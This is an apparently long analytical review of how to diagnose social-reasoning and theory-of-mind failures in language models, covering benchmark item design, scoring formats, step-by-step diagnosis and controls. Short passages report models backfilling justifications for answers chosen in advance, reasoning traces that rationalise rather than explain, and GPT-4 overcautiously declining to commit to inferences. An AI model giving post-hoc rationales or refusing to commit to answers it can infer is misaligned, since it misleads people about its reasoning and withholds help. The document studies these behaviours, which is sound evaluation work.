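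The 180-degree bow in NICE, which is labeled nonverbal communication, raises a similar doubt. GPT-5.5's explanation for its ranking was that the bow expressed politeness, while a human participant objected that nobody would really bow like that. The error could come from misreading gestures, from not knowing the customs for greeting strangers, or from not working out that a 180-degree bow would fold a person in half. The second cause belongs under sociocultural intelligence, a separate dimension in NICE, and the third isn't social.

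In SoMBench, the mixture of abilities is partly deliberate. The instructions for items on belief attribution, which *ZenGen* reproduces as an example, require a scene with at least three people whose beliefs come from different kinds of sources. At least one belief must be false, at least one must change, and some must be implicit in what people take for granted. The four questions, which all carry the same label, cover what a person believes, where each person's beliefs came from, what someone believes without saying so, and how all the beliefs fit together.

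SoMBench has separate task types for false beliefs and for what a remark takes for granted. The second is among its hardest, with an average score of 43.6% across 20 models. A model that is poor at recognizing what a remark takes for granted could also lose marks on belief attribution. Such overlaps can greatly affect scores. *SkillEval* (2026) describes a book-trading puzzle that requires two skills. Models that had mastered both solved it 74% of the time, compared with 22–33% for models that had mastered only one.

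Facets within a dimension may be particularly hard to separate. *ZenGen* describes a program, built for a different purpose, that reads a theory-of-mind question and selects the skill needed to answer it. On 320 questions from ToMBench, the program found the right family of skills 94.4% of the time but an acceptable specific skill only 74.4% of the time. Some of those errors may come from flaws in the program, but they still suggest that a question's content reveals its dimension more clearly than its facet, which is what a diagnosis is supposed to identify.

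A stricter review could test this directly by showing evaluators each item without its label and asking them to choose from the full list of facets. If most of them chose "nonverbal communication" for the item with the bow, that would support its label. If they split between that and "sociocultural rules", that would show that the item could not separate the two. This review would show only how people read an item, so tests for shortcuts would still be needed.

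### What happens when builders select the items that models fail

Slightly more than half of SoMBench's items (1,777 of 3,481) are rewritten versions. Favouring items that models get wrong keeps a benchmark from becoming too easy, but it can distort the comparisons needed for diagnosis.

Rewriting items can make comparisons between facets harder to interpret. Suppose models answer 80% of the original items correctly on both bargaining and empathy, but score 40% on the rewritten bargaining items and 70% on the rewritten empathy items. If half the items for each facet are originals, the error profile will show 60% for bargaining and 75% for empathy. The gap might mean that the models' grasp of bargaining is more fragile, or that the program that rewrote the items was better at writing hard bargaining items. SoMBench's records show which items are originals, so an analyst can check whether the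 gap appears on those alone.

Filtering items with a model can also distort comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models to filter four test sets, including Social IQa. They removed the items that simple classifiers could answer from the filtering model's internal representations. Stronger filtering models left items that were harder for all the models, but the ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places when tested on items it had helped filter. On Social IQa, the stronger models still tended to score higher.

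The SoMBench team filters with several models, which should spread this disadvantage, but a model used for filtering would probably still score lower than an equally able one that wasn't. A filter may also not work for other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed from a legal exam every item that one model could answer from the options alone. With the questions hidden, that model then scored 20% on the remaining items, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used for filtering, scored 52%.

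Keeping only the items that a model fails also keeps bad items, because a model will usually be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent failures that may come from bad keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which experts reviewed 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that automatic graders had rejected. They traced 143 of the rejections to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. Models do much worse on SoMBench than on those physics tests, so more of their errors are probably real, but social questions often lack the definite answer that physics problems usually have. Phang and colleagues found that, on two of their other test sets, filtering with stronger models left more of the items on which human annotators had disagreed.

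SoMBench's human review should catch many such items, since it comes after the filtering. Builders can also look for items on which most models agree on the same "wrong" answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) does this with medical questions. It identified 94 questions that all 12 models had missed and on which at least eight had chosen the same answer. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 found a problem with the key in 59 of them, such as an error or an equally defensible alternative. Removing all the questions the audit flagged barely changed the order of the models, so overall rankings can stay much the same despite some bad keys. Facet scores are more sensitive to bad keys because they rest on far fewer items.

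### Clean items and realistic ones

A simple scene makes an error easier to trace, but it leaves out some of what makes social life difficult. Suppose an aunt at a family dinner asks her niece how work is going. The niece lost her job last week and has told only her brother. She laughs and answers "never better". Her brother has to notice that the laugh is false while people are talking and passing dishes. A written item about the same moment might say that the niece "laughs a little too loudly" and leave out the activity around her. A model could do well on items like that and still overlook distress in a long, rambling call to a helpline.

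Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled their scenarios so that each item would correspond to one facet, whereas in real life people perceive, respond, manage emotions and follow norms all at once. They conclude that NICE is better suited to finding weaknesses in individual facets than to showing how well a model coordinates several abilities. *ZenGen* acknowledges a similar limitation of labelled abilities in general and calls for richer social episodes in future.

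Some facets can't be tested cleanly. In NICE, one facet of social perception is picking out the most important cue when several are present, so an item with a single cue can't test it. One facet of communication is staying consistent through a long conversation, which a short written scenario can only imitate.

One compromise is to test the same facet in a bare scene and again in a fuller one, and treat the difference as the effect of the extra material. SoMBench's short and long scenes allow a rough comparison, although they are not matched pairs. Average scores were almost identical, at 58.7% for short scenes and 58.9% for long ones. But models did better with short scenes on intention (by 7.7 percentage points) and empathy (5.6), and better with long scenes on identity and role (7.8) and bargaining (7.1). A long scene may make it harder to notice the one remark that reveals what someone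 intends, but it may also supply the background that makes a person's role clear. If so, testing with bare scenes would overestimate how well a model reads intentions in practice and underestimate how well it understands roles.

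## How answer format and scoring shape the errors seen

Even a well-written item can produce different errors depending on how the model has to answer and what counts as correct. For example, a model that always picks the best of three replies may still be unable to recognise the worst one, and many formats would not reveal this.

### Ranking three responses

In NICE, Qi and colleagues tell the model to output only its ranking of the three responses, such as 2-1-3. There are six possible orders. In an invented example, a new colleague spills coffee on his shirt during a meeting. The best response is to pass him a napkin quietly, the middle one is to ask across the table whether he is all right, and the worst is to joke that he needs a bib.

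| Order given | Best response first? | Worst response last? | Pairs in the right order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napkin, question, joke | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Napkin, joke, question | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| Question, napkin, joke | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Question, joke, napkin | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| Joke, napkin, question | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| Joke, question, napkin | No | No | 0 | 0 |

A model that guesses will rank three responses in the correct order one time in six, but it would pick the best of the three one time in three. Scores on the ranking task can therefore look worse than they are. GPT-5.5's 36.1% on communication is more than twice the 16.7% expected from guessing, but the same score would be barely better than guessing if the task were only to pick the best response.

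The zeros also cover quite different mistakes. A model that answers "napkin, joke, question" picks the best response but misjudges how bad the joke is. A model that answers "question, napkin, joke" picks a slightly tactless response but correctly ranks the joke last. The first mistake matters more to a company screening staff messages for hurtful remarks, and the second matters more to one using a model to write the messages. Partial credit for each correctly ordered pair would not separate the two models, because both get two pairs right. Reporting how often a model puts the best response first and, separately, how often it puts the worst one last would distinguish them. Anyone with the models' rankings could calculate both rates without running new tests.

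Scoring the whole order also combines two judgements in one mark. A model that finds the best response 90% of the time, and then orders the other two correctly 80% of the time, scores 72%. A facet can therefore look weak just because its middle and worst responses are close in quality. Chance also plays a part, because the test randomly draws one set of three responses from each item, and an item with two responses in each grade has eight possible sets.

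Some zeros could come from the scoring program, which reads the first three different digits from 1 to 3 in the model's output. If a model wrote "Of the 3 responses, my order is 2-1-3", the program would record 3-2-1. The instructions forbid any extra text, so this is probably rare among leading models.

### The 180-degree bow

In the NICE item about a first meeting, all the people and models chose the same best response, but most people ranked the 180-degree bow last and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. This item may be the only one for its facet, nonverbal communication. Qi and colleagues report that models score 24.8 percentage points below people on the facet, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus getting everything right and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 getting everything wrong. These figures would fit a single item that ten of the 14 people and seven of the 15 model runs answered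 correctly. If so, the models' weakness in nonverbal communication appears only under the ranking format, and there would have been no gap if the item had asked only for the best response.

Qi and colleagues think the models give too much credit for open displays of deference and too little blame for behaviour that does not suit the situation. GPT-5.5's appeal to politeness fits this reading. *SocialEval* (Zhou, Chen and Shi, 2025) lends it some outside support, finding that language models prefer positive social behaviour even when it makes them fail at their goal. That tendency is broader than excessive deference, but it might well keep a model from ranking any polite gesture last.

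Another interpretation is that the models did not detect that the act is physically absurd. The human participant's objection to the bow fits this interpretation better than the first. GPT-5.5's explanation doesn't show which is right, because a model that missed the absurdity would also call the bow polite. The explanation was also a reply to a follow-up question, so it may not describe what produced the ranking.

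A ranking is also only relative, so a model that ranks the bow above the remaining response may still rate the bow as ridiculous.

New items could help decide between these readings. One item could replace the bow with kneeling and touching the floor with one's forehead, which is possible but far too deferential for most first meetings. A model that overvalues deference should still rank it second. Another item could use an impossible act that shows no deference, such as shaking hands with someone across the street. A model that ranks this second probably has trouble judging whether an action is physically possible, and training it to be less deferential would not help.

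### Four formats, four levels of difficulty

NICE uses one answer format throughout, so format cannot explain why a model scores higher on one dimension than another. SoMBench uses four formats, and the average scores of the 20 models in *ZenGen* differ greatly from one format to another.

| Format | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 713 | 94.47% |
| Multiple answers | 626 | 55.60% |
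| Judgement of a claim | 1,661 | 64.06% |
| Open-ended | 481 | 62.86% |

*ZenGen* attributes the low score on multiple-answer questions to models noticing one obvious social cue and losing track of the others. That may be partly right, but the scoring rule alone could produce much of the drop, because an answer counts as correct only if the whole set of chosen options matches the key. A model that judges each of four options correctly 86% of the time, independently of the rest, will get the whole set right only about 55% of the time. Marking each option separately would show whether models miss most of the cues or make just one mistake per question.

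The score for judgement questions is hard to interpret for a different reason: the model has to give a rationale as well as a verdict, and it is unclear whether the rationale counts. If there are two possible verdicts and only the verdict counts, 64% is a poor result because guessing earns 50%, but it is respectable if the rationale must also be right, because guessing then earns almost nothing. The main text of *ZenGen* describes exact matching for every format except the open-ended one, while an appendix mentions templates for having a language model grade judgement answers. Nearly half of SoMBench items are judgement questions, so this ambiguity also affects the total score.

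Scores vary most between models on open-ended questions, from 34.47% to 82.20%, compared with 42.69% to 72.08% overall. LLM judges rate each open-ended answer, which counts as correct if its rating reaches a fixed threshold, so an answer just below the threshold counts the same as a completely wrong one. Some of the variation between models may also reflect how well they write an analysis rather than how well they understand the people in the scene.

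### Why the format has to be constant

SoMBench's highest and lowest format averages are 38.9 percentage points apart, while the averages for its three dimensions differ by at most 3.4 points: 65.86% for mentalizing, 67.65% for social norms and 69.29% for strategic navigation. Because scores vary so much by format, a modest difference in the mix of question formats could create or hide a difference between dimensions.

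Suppose that models are equally good at two facets, and that each format is equally hard in both. Single-choice questions make up 30% of the items for the first facet and 15% for the second, and the rest are judgement questions. At the average scores in the table, models would get 73.2% on the first facet and 68.6% on the second. A developer might then focus training on the second facet, although the models have no particular weakness there. A difference of about 11 percentage points in the share of single-choice questions would be enough to produce the whole 3.4-point gap between SoMBench's dimensions.

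Facet scores are therefore comparable only if the format is held constant. An analyst can compare facets within one format, or average scores across formats with the same weights for every facet. *ZenGen* weights the formats equally when it compares SoMBench with other benchmarks on six shared abilities. SoMBench labels every item by format, so an analyst with item-level results could do the same for all facets.

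A profile based only on single-choice questions would be nearly flat, because models get almost all of them right. Multiple-answer questions leave more room for differences, but there are only about nine per type of task, so each facet score would be imprecise. Weighting the groups equally keeps all the items but gives small groups as much influence as large ones.

Even keeping the format constant doesn't completely isolate the facet, because SoMBench changes the content of a question along with its format. For belief attribution, the single-choice question is about what one person believes, and the multiple-answer question is about where several people's beliefs came from. The second would probably be harder in any format. To measure the effect of format alone, the team would have to pose the same question in two ways. For example, it could ask a model to select everyone who knows about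 a surprise party, and separately ask whether each person knows.

### Who tells the story, and how long it is

Models also scored slightly higher on scenes told in the third person (59.82% on average) than on scenes told in the first person (57.76%). All 20 models did better in the third person, by between 0.2 and 4.3 points. First-person scenes may be harder because the narrator can be wrong. If she writes "my sister has forgotten my birthday", a model has to treat this as her belief, even though nobody else in the story contradicts her.

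The effect of narrative voice is much larger for some abilities. Models scored 9.7 points higher on identity and role and 8.7 higher on perspective when scenes were in the third person. They scored 3.8 points higher on desire and 2.7 higher on the internalisation of norms when scenes were in the first person. The result for desire makes some sense, since a narrator can say what she wants. But some of these differences may come from the scenes themselves, unless the same scenes appear in both voices.

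Scene length barely changes the average score, because its effects on different abilities cancel out, but it can change the error profile. If a benchmark tested intention only with short scenes and bargaining only with long ones, both scores would probably be about seven points higher than if the lengths were reversed.

The near-zero average also doesn't show that models cope well with long conversations, such as the months of messages a companion app may have to keep track of. SoMBench counts any scene over 500 characters as long, and the instructions for belief attribution call for 800 to 1,200 Chinese characters, roughly a page.

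### Averages that do not agree

The figures in *ZenGen* need some caution, because its breakdowns imply different overall averages. Weighting the four format averages by their numbers of items gives 68.6%:

(713 × 94.47 + 626 × 55.60 + 1,661 × 64.06 + 481 × 62.86) / 3,481 = 68.6

Yet only three of the 20 models score that high overall: Claude Opus 4.8 (72.08%), GPT-5.4 (69.35%) and GPT-5.5 (69.09%). The fifth-place model scores 63.54%. Even if the ten models between the top five and the bottom five had all scored 63.54%, the average of all 20 would be only 60.6%.

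Different weights would not remove the discrepancy. Even without any single-choice questions, the format averages would imply 61.9%. No weighting of the three dimension averages can yield 60.6%, because the lowest is 65.86%. The averages by perspective and by scene length all lie between 57% and 60%, which is consistent with the ranking of the models. The figures seem to fall into two groups, at least eight points apart if each covers the same models and items. *ZenGen* does not explain this difference where it reports the figures.

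The groups may come from runs with different settings. *ZenGen* gives a second set of SoMBench scores in its comparison of trained models, where Qwen3-8B gets 49.24%, compared with 42.69% in the main evaluation, and GPT-5.5 gets 68.69%, compared with 69.09%. Models in that comparison could reason at length before answering, while the sample prompt for the main evaluation requires the answer alone. The longer reasoning may have helped the smaller model, but GPT-5.5's score changed only slightly, so this difference in settings probably could not raise the average of 20 models by eight points.

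Alternatively, the paper may mix results from different stages of the work. It gives the average score for predicting how a conflict will escalate as 44.2% in a table and 49.2% in the text. For recognising what a remark takes for granted, the gap between the best and worst models is 31.4 points in the table and 42.1 in the text.

Scores on single-choice questions differ from those on the other formats by around 30 points or more, so a correction of this size would probably not eliminate the gap. It might change the order of the three dimensions, since less than two points separate each from the next.

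## Finding the step where a social judgement goes wrong

A facet score shows which kind of situation a model handles badly, but not where its judgement went wrong. A second way to locate an error is to split one judgement into steps and score each one. Researchers usually take the steps from social information processing theory, which also shaped NICE. The steps are noticing the cues, interpreting them, choosing a response and carrying it out. Step-by-step scoring follows one scene through every step, whereas NICE uses different scenes for different steps, so a model's success at reading one scene can't explain its bad response to another.

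Suppose that on Monday Lena tells her team's group chat that her daughter is having an operation on Thursday. On Tuesday her manager, Omar, asks in the chat whether she can write an extra report by Friday. An hour later she answers, "Sure, no problem, I'll find the time somehow." Omar asks an AI assistant to draft his reply. A considerate draft might be a private message offering to give the report to Tom, a colleague.

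| Step that fails | What the model does | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Overlooks Monday's message | "Great, thanks, Lena!" |
| Interpreting | Notices the operation but takes "no problem" literally | "Great, thanks! Hope Thursday goes well." |
| Choosing a response | Sees that she felt unable to refuse, and decides to correct her | "If you're too busy, you need to say so." |
| Carrying it out | Decides to relieve her of the report, but does it tactlessly in the group chat | "Lena can't cope this week, so Tom will do it." |

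The draft alone doesn't always show which step went wrong. A model might also write "Great, thanks, Lena!" after noticing the operation and deciding it was irrelevant to the report. Reading the chat more carefully wouldn't help that model, because it needs to learn to recognise a reluctant yes.

### Asking about each step separately

The simplest way to separate the steps is to ask several questions about the same scene. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, then whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and finally, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

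| Share correct | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, but usually judged her purchase unreasonable. Its score of 15.3% on this judgement is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be guesswork. The model probably based its judgement on what the reader knows instead of what Mary knows.

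Gu and colleagues then added the model's own answer about awareness to the prompt for the later questions. Claude's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, so its main problem was failing to apply that answer. GPT-4o's rose only to 42.2%, so it often misjudged Mary even with the relevant fact in the prompt. Including the answer also hints that awareness matters, which might have helped by itself. But a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely changed either model's scores, so a hint of that kind was not enough.

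These models are now old, and later results are mixed. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Social-R1*, a paper on training models to reason about social situations. GPT-5 scored 73.5% on behaviour and 49.1% on judgement, and about 99% on both with the reminder. However, GPT-4o scored 69.6% on judgement, compared with 15.3% in the original study, and its weakest step was now behaviour. Differences in the prompt or the model version may explain this change. A developer trying to improve GPT-4o would work on a different step depending on which study they used.

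*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) expresses the difference between knowing and applying as a single number:

gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that require using them

The gap can be misleading on its own, because a model that is bad at both kinds of question has a small gap. In the original SimpleToM results, GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% on awareness and averaged 18.4% on the other two questions, a gap of 18 points. GPT-5 did far better on every question, but its gap was 46 points. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* therefore reports both accuracies alongside the gap.

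### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

SimpleToM's questions are all about other people's actions, but in the workplace scene the assistant also has to decide what to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behaviour. They argue that most benchmarks test only the literal kind. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner's next move will act on the prediction, but this needs testing in language models.

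Their simplest test is rock, paper, scissors, played for 100 rounds against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the average number of points per round that a player loses by not making the best move:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward for the best move in round t, and rₜ is the reward the player received. Always winning gives a regret of 0, and playing at random gives about 1. The last column below shows what the regret would have been if the player had always made the best reply to its own prediction.

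| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 could predict almost every move but played hardly better than at random, so it seems to fail at choosing a response. In a further experiment that supports this, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.238 even when the prompt stated the partner's actual move. That was almost three times the regret of the simple program, which had to discover the pattern. But the regret fell to 0.103 when Riemer and colleagues also told the model to maximise its reward and removed the table of payoffs from the prompt. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in handling a long prompt, which isn't a social weakness.

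The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, shows the opposite pattern. It played better than its predictions would have allowed. This is a problem for step-by-step diagnosis, which assumes that each step builds on the one before. A model that can act well without a correct prediction may not be going through the steps, at least not in the form the researchers ask about. Its play was also uneven, with regret rising to 0.906 against a partner that reacted to its moves.

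*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with newer models and a task more like teamwork. Small groups of agents must arrange objects in a simulated house. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages, and at the end it answers questions about what its partners know. On the harder half of the benchmark, Gemini Pro passed 63.3% of the knowledge tests but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. On the standard half it did better on the tasks, completing 39.2% of them and passing 27.5% of the knowledge tests.

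The gap on the harder half is partly due to how the benchmark was made. The program that wrote the tasks worked from examples, and for the harder half, more of those examples were tasks that leading models had failed. This would tend to make the tasks harder to complete without making the knowledge questions harder. The individual failures are more informative than the gap. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of them. In eight, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it had found out. In seven, an agent shared a crucial fact only after a partner had acted on a wrong guess. In both kinds of failure, the agent failed to act on what others didn't know.

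### From a good analysis to a good reply

The last step, carrying out a response, is hard to test without asking the model to write something. In SI-Bench, Huang and colleagues had models reply to difficult messages. Before replying, each model wrote down the other person's motivation, its cause and the emotion behind it, and then the model's own aim and strategy. Three graduate students scored every part from 0 to 10.

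Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human expert at explaining motivation but not at writing the reply. In the steps between, its lead shrank to 0.5 points on the aim of the reply, and it fell 0.1 behind on strategy. The scales aren't strictly comparable, since an analysis earns 10 for deep insight, while a reply earns 10 for skilfully taking the lead in the conversation and 5 for being safe and pleasant. A model may therefore lose marks for a safe reply even when it has understood the situation correctly.

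Some failures clearly occur in the last step, when the model writes its reply. Huang and colleagues examined cases where the analysis scored 10 but the reply based on it scored 0. In one, the model sensibly planned to "shift the topic" after a request for a call, but did so too literally. When it replied without writing an analysis, it gently moved the conversation from arranging a call to keeping each other company.

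Good replies don't seem to require a good written analysis, however. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character scored only 2.63 on motivation, but its direct replies averaged 5.00. That was better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max, which scored about twice as high on motivation. Doubao may have understood more than it could explain, or it may have learned what a suitable reply looks like without understanding the sender.

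### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through a problem before answering, so researchers can look for the faulty step without asking extra questions. Wu and colleagues had people audit traces for 80 items from eight benchmarks, using four steps: noticing cues, interpreting them, clarifying the goal and selecting a response. The strong models used for comparison noticed the right cues more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by nearly 25 points at the interpretation step.

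A fall of 25 points is about 20 of the 80 cases, too many to attribute to chance. Noticing may still be hard for these models. Suppose a model noticed the right cues in 82% of cases and interpreted them correctly in 58%, and never interpreted correctly after missing a cue. Noticing would then be the first step to fail in 18% of cases, and interpretation in 24%. Wu and colleagues also selected items that required theory of mind, so they were likely to find failures at interpretation, and noticing is easier in a short written story than in a week of group messages.

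Wu and colleagues score traces automatically, using a language model and a rubric that follows the order of the steps. A trace that misses key cues can score at most 0.2 out of 1, one that has the right cues but misreads someone's mental state at most 0.5, and one with a weak link between goal and action at most 0.7. The score therefore shows roughly where the first error occurred. It reveals little about later steps, so a model that overlooks Lena's message on Monday gets no credit for tact.

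### Right answers from wrong steps

If every step depended on the one before, a model could not choose the right answer more often than it got the earlier steps right. In the audit, however, a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on whether its final answers were correct often scored higher on the final answer than on the earlier steps. This can happen with multiple-choice questions because a model can guess or pick the option whose wording best matches the story. Wu and colleagues describe one form of this, "answer-driven backfilling", in which the model chooses an option first and then constructs a justification for it.

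Part of the evidence is that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B often referred to the answer options more than five times in the first quarter of a trace. Referring to the options early isn't necessarily a fault, though. One item describes a robot that lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. The robot spins on the spot, and the model has to say what the robot is imitating. DeepSeek-R1 ruled out the cloud and the planet because the robot could not have seen them, which is sound reasoning about what the robot knows.

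In an example that Wu and colleagues present as human-like reasoning, the model they trained seems to reach the right answer through a wrong step. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her elderly mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, most likely to a museum according to the answer key. Nothing in the story suggests that Ethan likes museums or that her mother is coming. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek and was marked wrong. Wu and colleagues' model chose the museum because Isabella might want to accommodate her mother.

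The answer key is probably faulty, which can distort the scoring of reasoning steps as well as answers. OpenAI's o3 was shown the keyed answer and then wrote the reference reasoning used for automatic scoring. On an item like Isabella's, o3 would have had to invent a justification for that answer, and a trace with sound reasoning would lose marks for differing from o3's.

### Types of error in the traces

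"Interpretation" covers many kinds of mistake. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies five recurring types of error in traces that led to wrong answers on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. The examples below illustrate them using the workplace scene, with two added details: Tom joined the chat on Tuesday and can't see older messages, and Omar has told only the assistant that Tom is free.

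| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | The model relies on something the text doesn't support | "Lena has already started the report." |
| State tracking | It loses track of events or of who saw them | "Tom read Lena's message on Monday." |
| Perspective attribution | It answers from the wrong point of view, often its own | "Lena knows that Tom is free." |
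| Discourse misinterpretation | It treats a remark as an established fact | "Lena said it was no problem, so it isn't one." |
| Commonsense and causal error | It imposes a familiar script that doesn't fit | "Lena is negotiating for a reward." |

Knowing these types helps a developer more than knowing only that a model interprets situations poorly. A model that loses track of who was present may need a better record of events, but that wouldn't help a model that takes polite remarks literally. Gong and colleagues do not report how often each type occurs, however, so developers can't tell from the list which to fix first. The list also contains no errors in choosing or carrying out a response, presumably because most of the benchmark questions are about what people think, want or feel.

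Some failures may come from limits on response length rather than errors in reasoning. On Hi-ToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning. However, they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models process, wherever the model allowed it. In English that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. If the limit applied here, many of these responses may have been cut off before giving an answer.

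### Does the trace show the cause?

A faulty sentence in a trace may not have caused the wrong answer. Riemer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. A trace is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model writes the trace first and can use it. Even so, the trace may only rationalise an answer that the model would have given anyway.

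A mistake in a model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its wrong answer. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When asked to think step by step, it gave the same wrong answer, and its reasoning described the danger of the snake but didn't mention that the neighbour couldn't see it. That omission can't have caused the original answer, which GPT-4o gave without any written reasoning.

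A better test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues removed one part of the written analysis at a time, using 100 conversations per model. When Doubao 1.5 Pro no longer had to write about the other person's motivation, its average reply score rose from 4.32 to 5.91. Since its analysis of motivation had also received very low marks, the rise suggests that the bad analysis was making its replies worse. For Qwen 2.5 Max, removing any part lowered the score. So the written steps affect the replies, but each step's effect varies by model.

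When Gong and colleagues removed the answer options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. They take this as evidence that the model had been matching options rather than working out the answer. The reasoning traces support that reading, but a model with no options to discuss is also less likely to reach the length limit, which could explain some of the gain.

For the workplace scene, a developer could supply the correct result of one step and leave the rest to the model. If the prompt states that Lena felt unable to refuse and the draft becomes considerate, the model had probably failed at noticing or interpreting. If the model still tells her off in the draft, it is failing at choosing a response. Like Gu and colleagues' reminder, the added sentence also gives the model a hint about what matters, so a comparison prompt should draw attention to Lena's reply without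 explaining it. This method doesn't require the trace to reflect the model's actual reasoning, and it also works for models such as o3, whose full reasoning OpenAI does not disclose.

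## Ruling out causes that are not social

Even when a developer knows which step of a judgement failed, the cause may have little to do with understanding people. The model may have lost track of an object or misunderstood the question. A model can also answer correctly by using a shortcut instead of the facet being tested. Controls are extra questions or altered items that help to separate that facet from these other causes.

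A test of faux pas shows how much non-social causes can affect scores. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used stories such as one in which Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them. The model has to say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the correct answer to this kind of question is no in every story. LLaMA2-70B had a perfect score in 14 of 15 runs and beat the human participants. GPT-4 scored well below the humans, usually because it answered that the story didn't give enough information.

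Strachan and colleagues then asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. It had made the inference but avoided committing to it. They also wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no hint. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to suit the version. LLaMA2 gave much the same answers whether the remark implied knowledge or gave no hint, so its perfect score may have come from a habit of attributing ignorance. A developer relying on the original scores would have misjudged both models.

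### Other causes of wrong and right answers

Most of the examples below use the story in which Anna puts her umbrella in the cupboard and Ben moves it to the car while she is out.

| Answer | Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Losing track of events | The model misses that Anna had left the room |
| Wrong | Missing physical knowledge | The cupboard has a glass door, and the model doesn't infer that Anna can see inside |
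| Wrong | Misreading the question or format | The model says where Anna should look, not where she will |
| Wrong | Excessive caution | The model answers that nobody can know where Anna will look |
| Wrong | A different convention | A guest declines more food, and the model takes this as final where the key expects the host to offer again |
| Right | A memorised story | In most such stories, the answer is the object's first location |
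| Right | A lexical cue | The correct option shares the most words with the question |
| Right | A plausible guess | People keep umbrellas in cupboards more often than in cars |
| Right | A generally agreeable option | The kindest reply is nearly always the key |

Whether a cause counts as a distraction depends on which skill the item is labeled as testing. An item on social norms may test whether a model knows when a host should offer food again, but needing that knowledge is a distraction in an item on reading intentions. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that the expression of theory of mind varies with culture even among people, so an unexpected answer may follow a convention that the item's writer didn't share.

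### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is a factual question about the same story, such as "Where is the umbrella now?" or "Was Anna in the room when Ben moved it?" If a model gets the second question wrong, its answer about Anna's belief is weak evidence of whether it understands beliefs. But the factual questions have to be about as hard as the social ones. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) asked models both kinds of question about the same long stories. The models made slightly more than twice as many errors on mental states as on facts, but these errors fell on the same few questions, which may simply have been hard.

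A model may also state the facts correctly when asked and still not use them. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* uses a stricter control by giving the model a verified record of events. Any remaining errors are stronger evidence that the model has trouble reasoning about beliefs.

A matched non-social version keeps the structure of the problem but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs. For example, Anna photographs the umbrella in the cupboard, Ben then moves it to the car, and the model is asked where the umbrella is in the photograph. The photograph is out of date, as Anna's belief is in the social version. A model that fails both versions may have a general problem with outdated information, while failure on the belief version alone suggests a social weakness. This comparison examines one ability at a time, unlike the correlation between social scores and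 general ability across many models.

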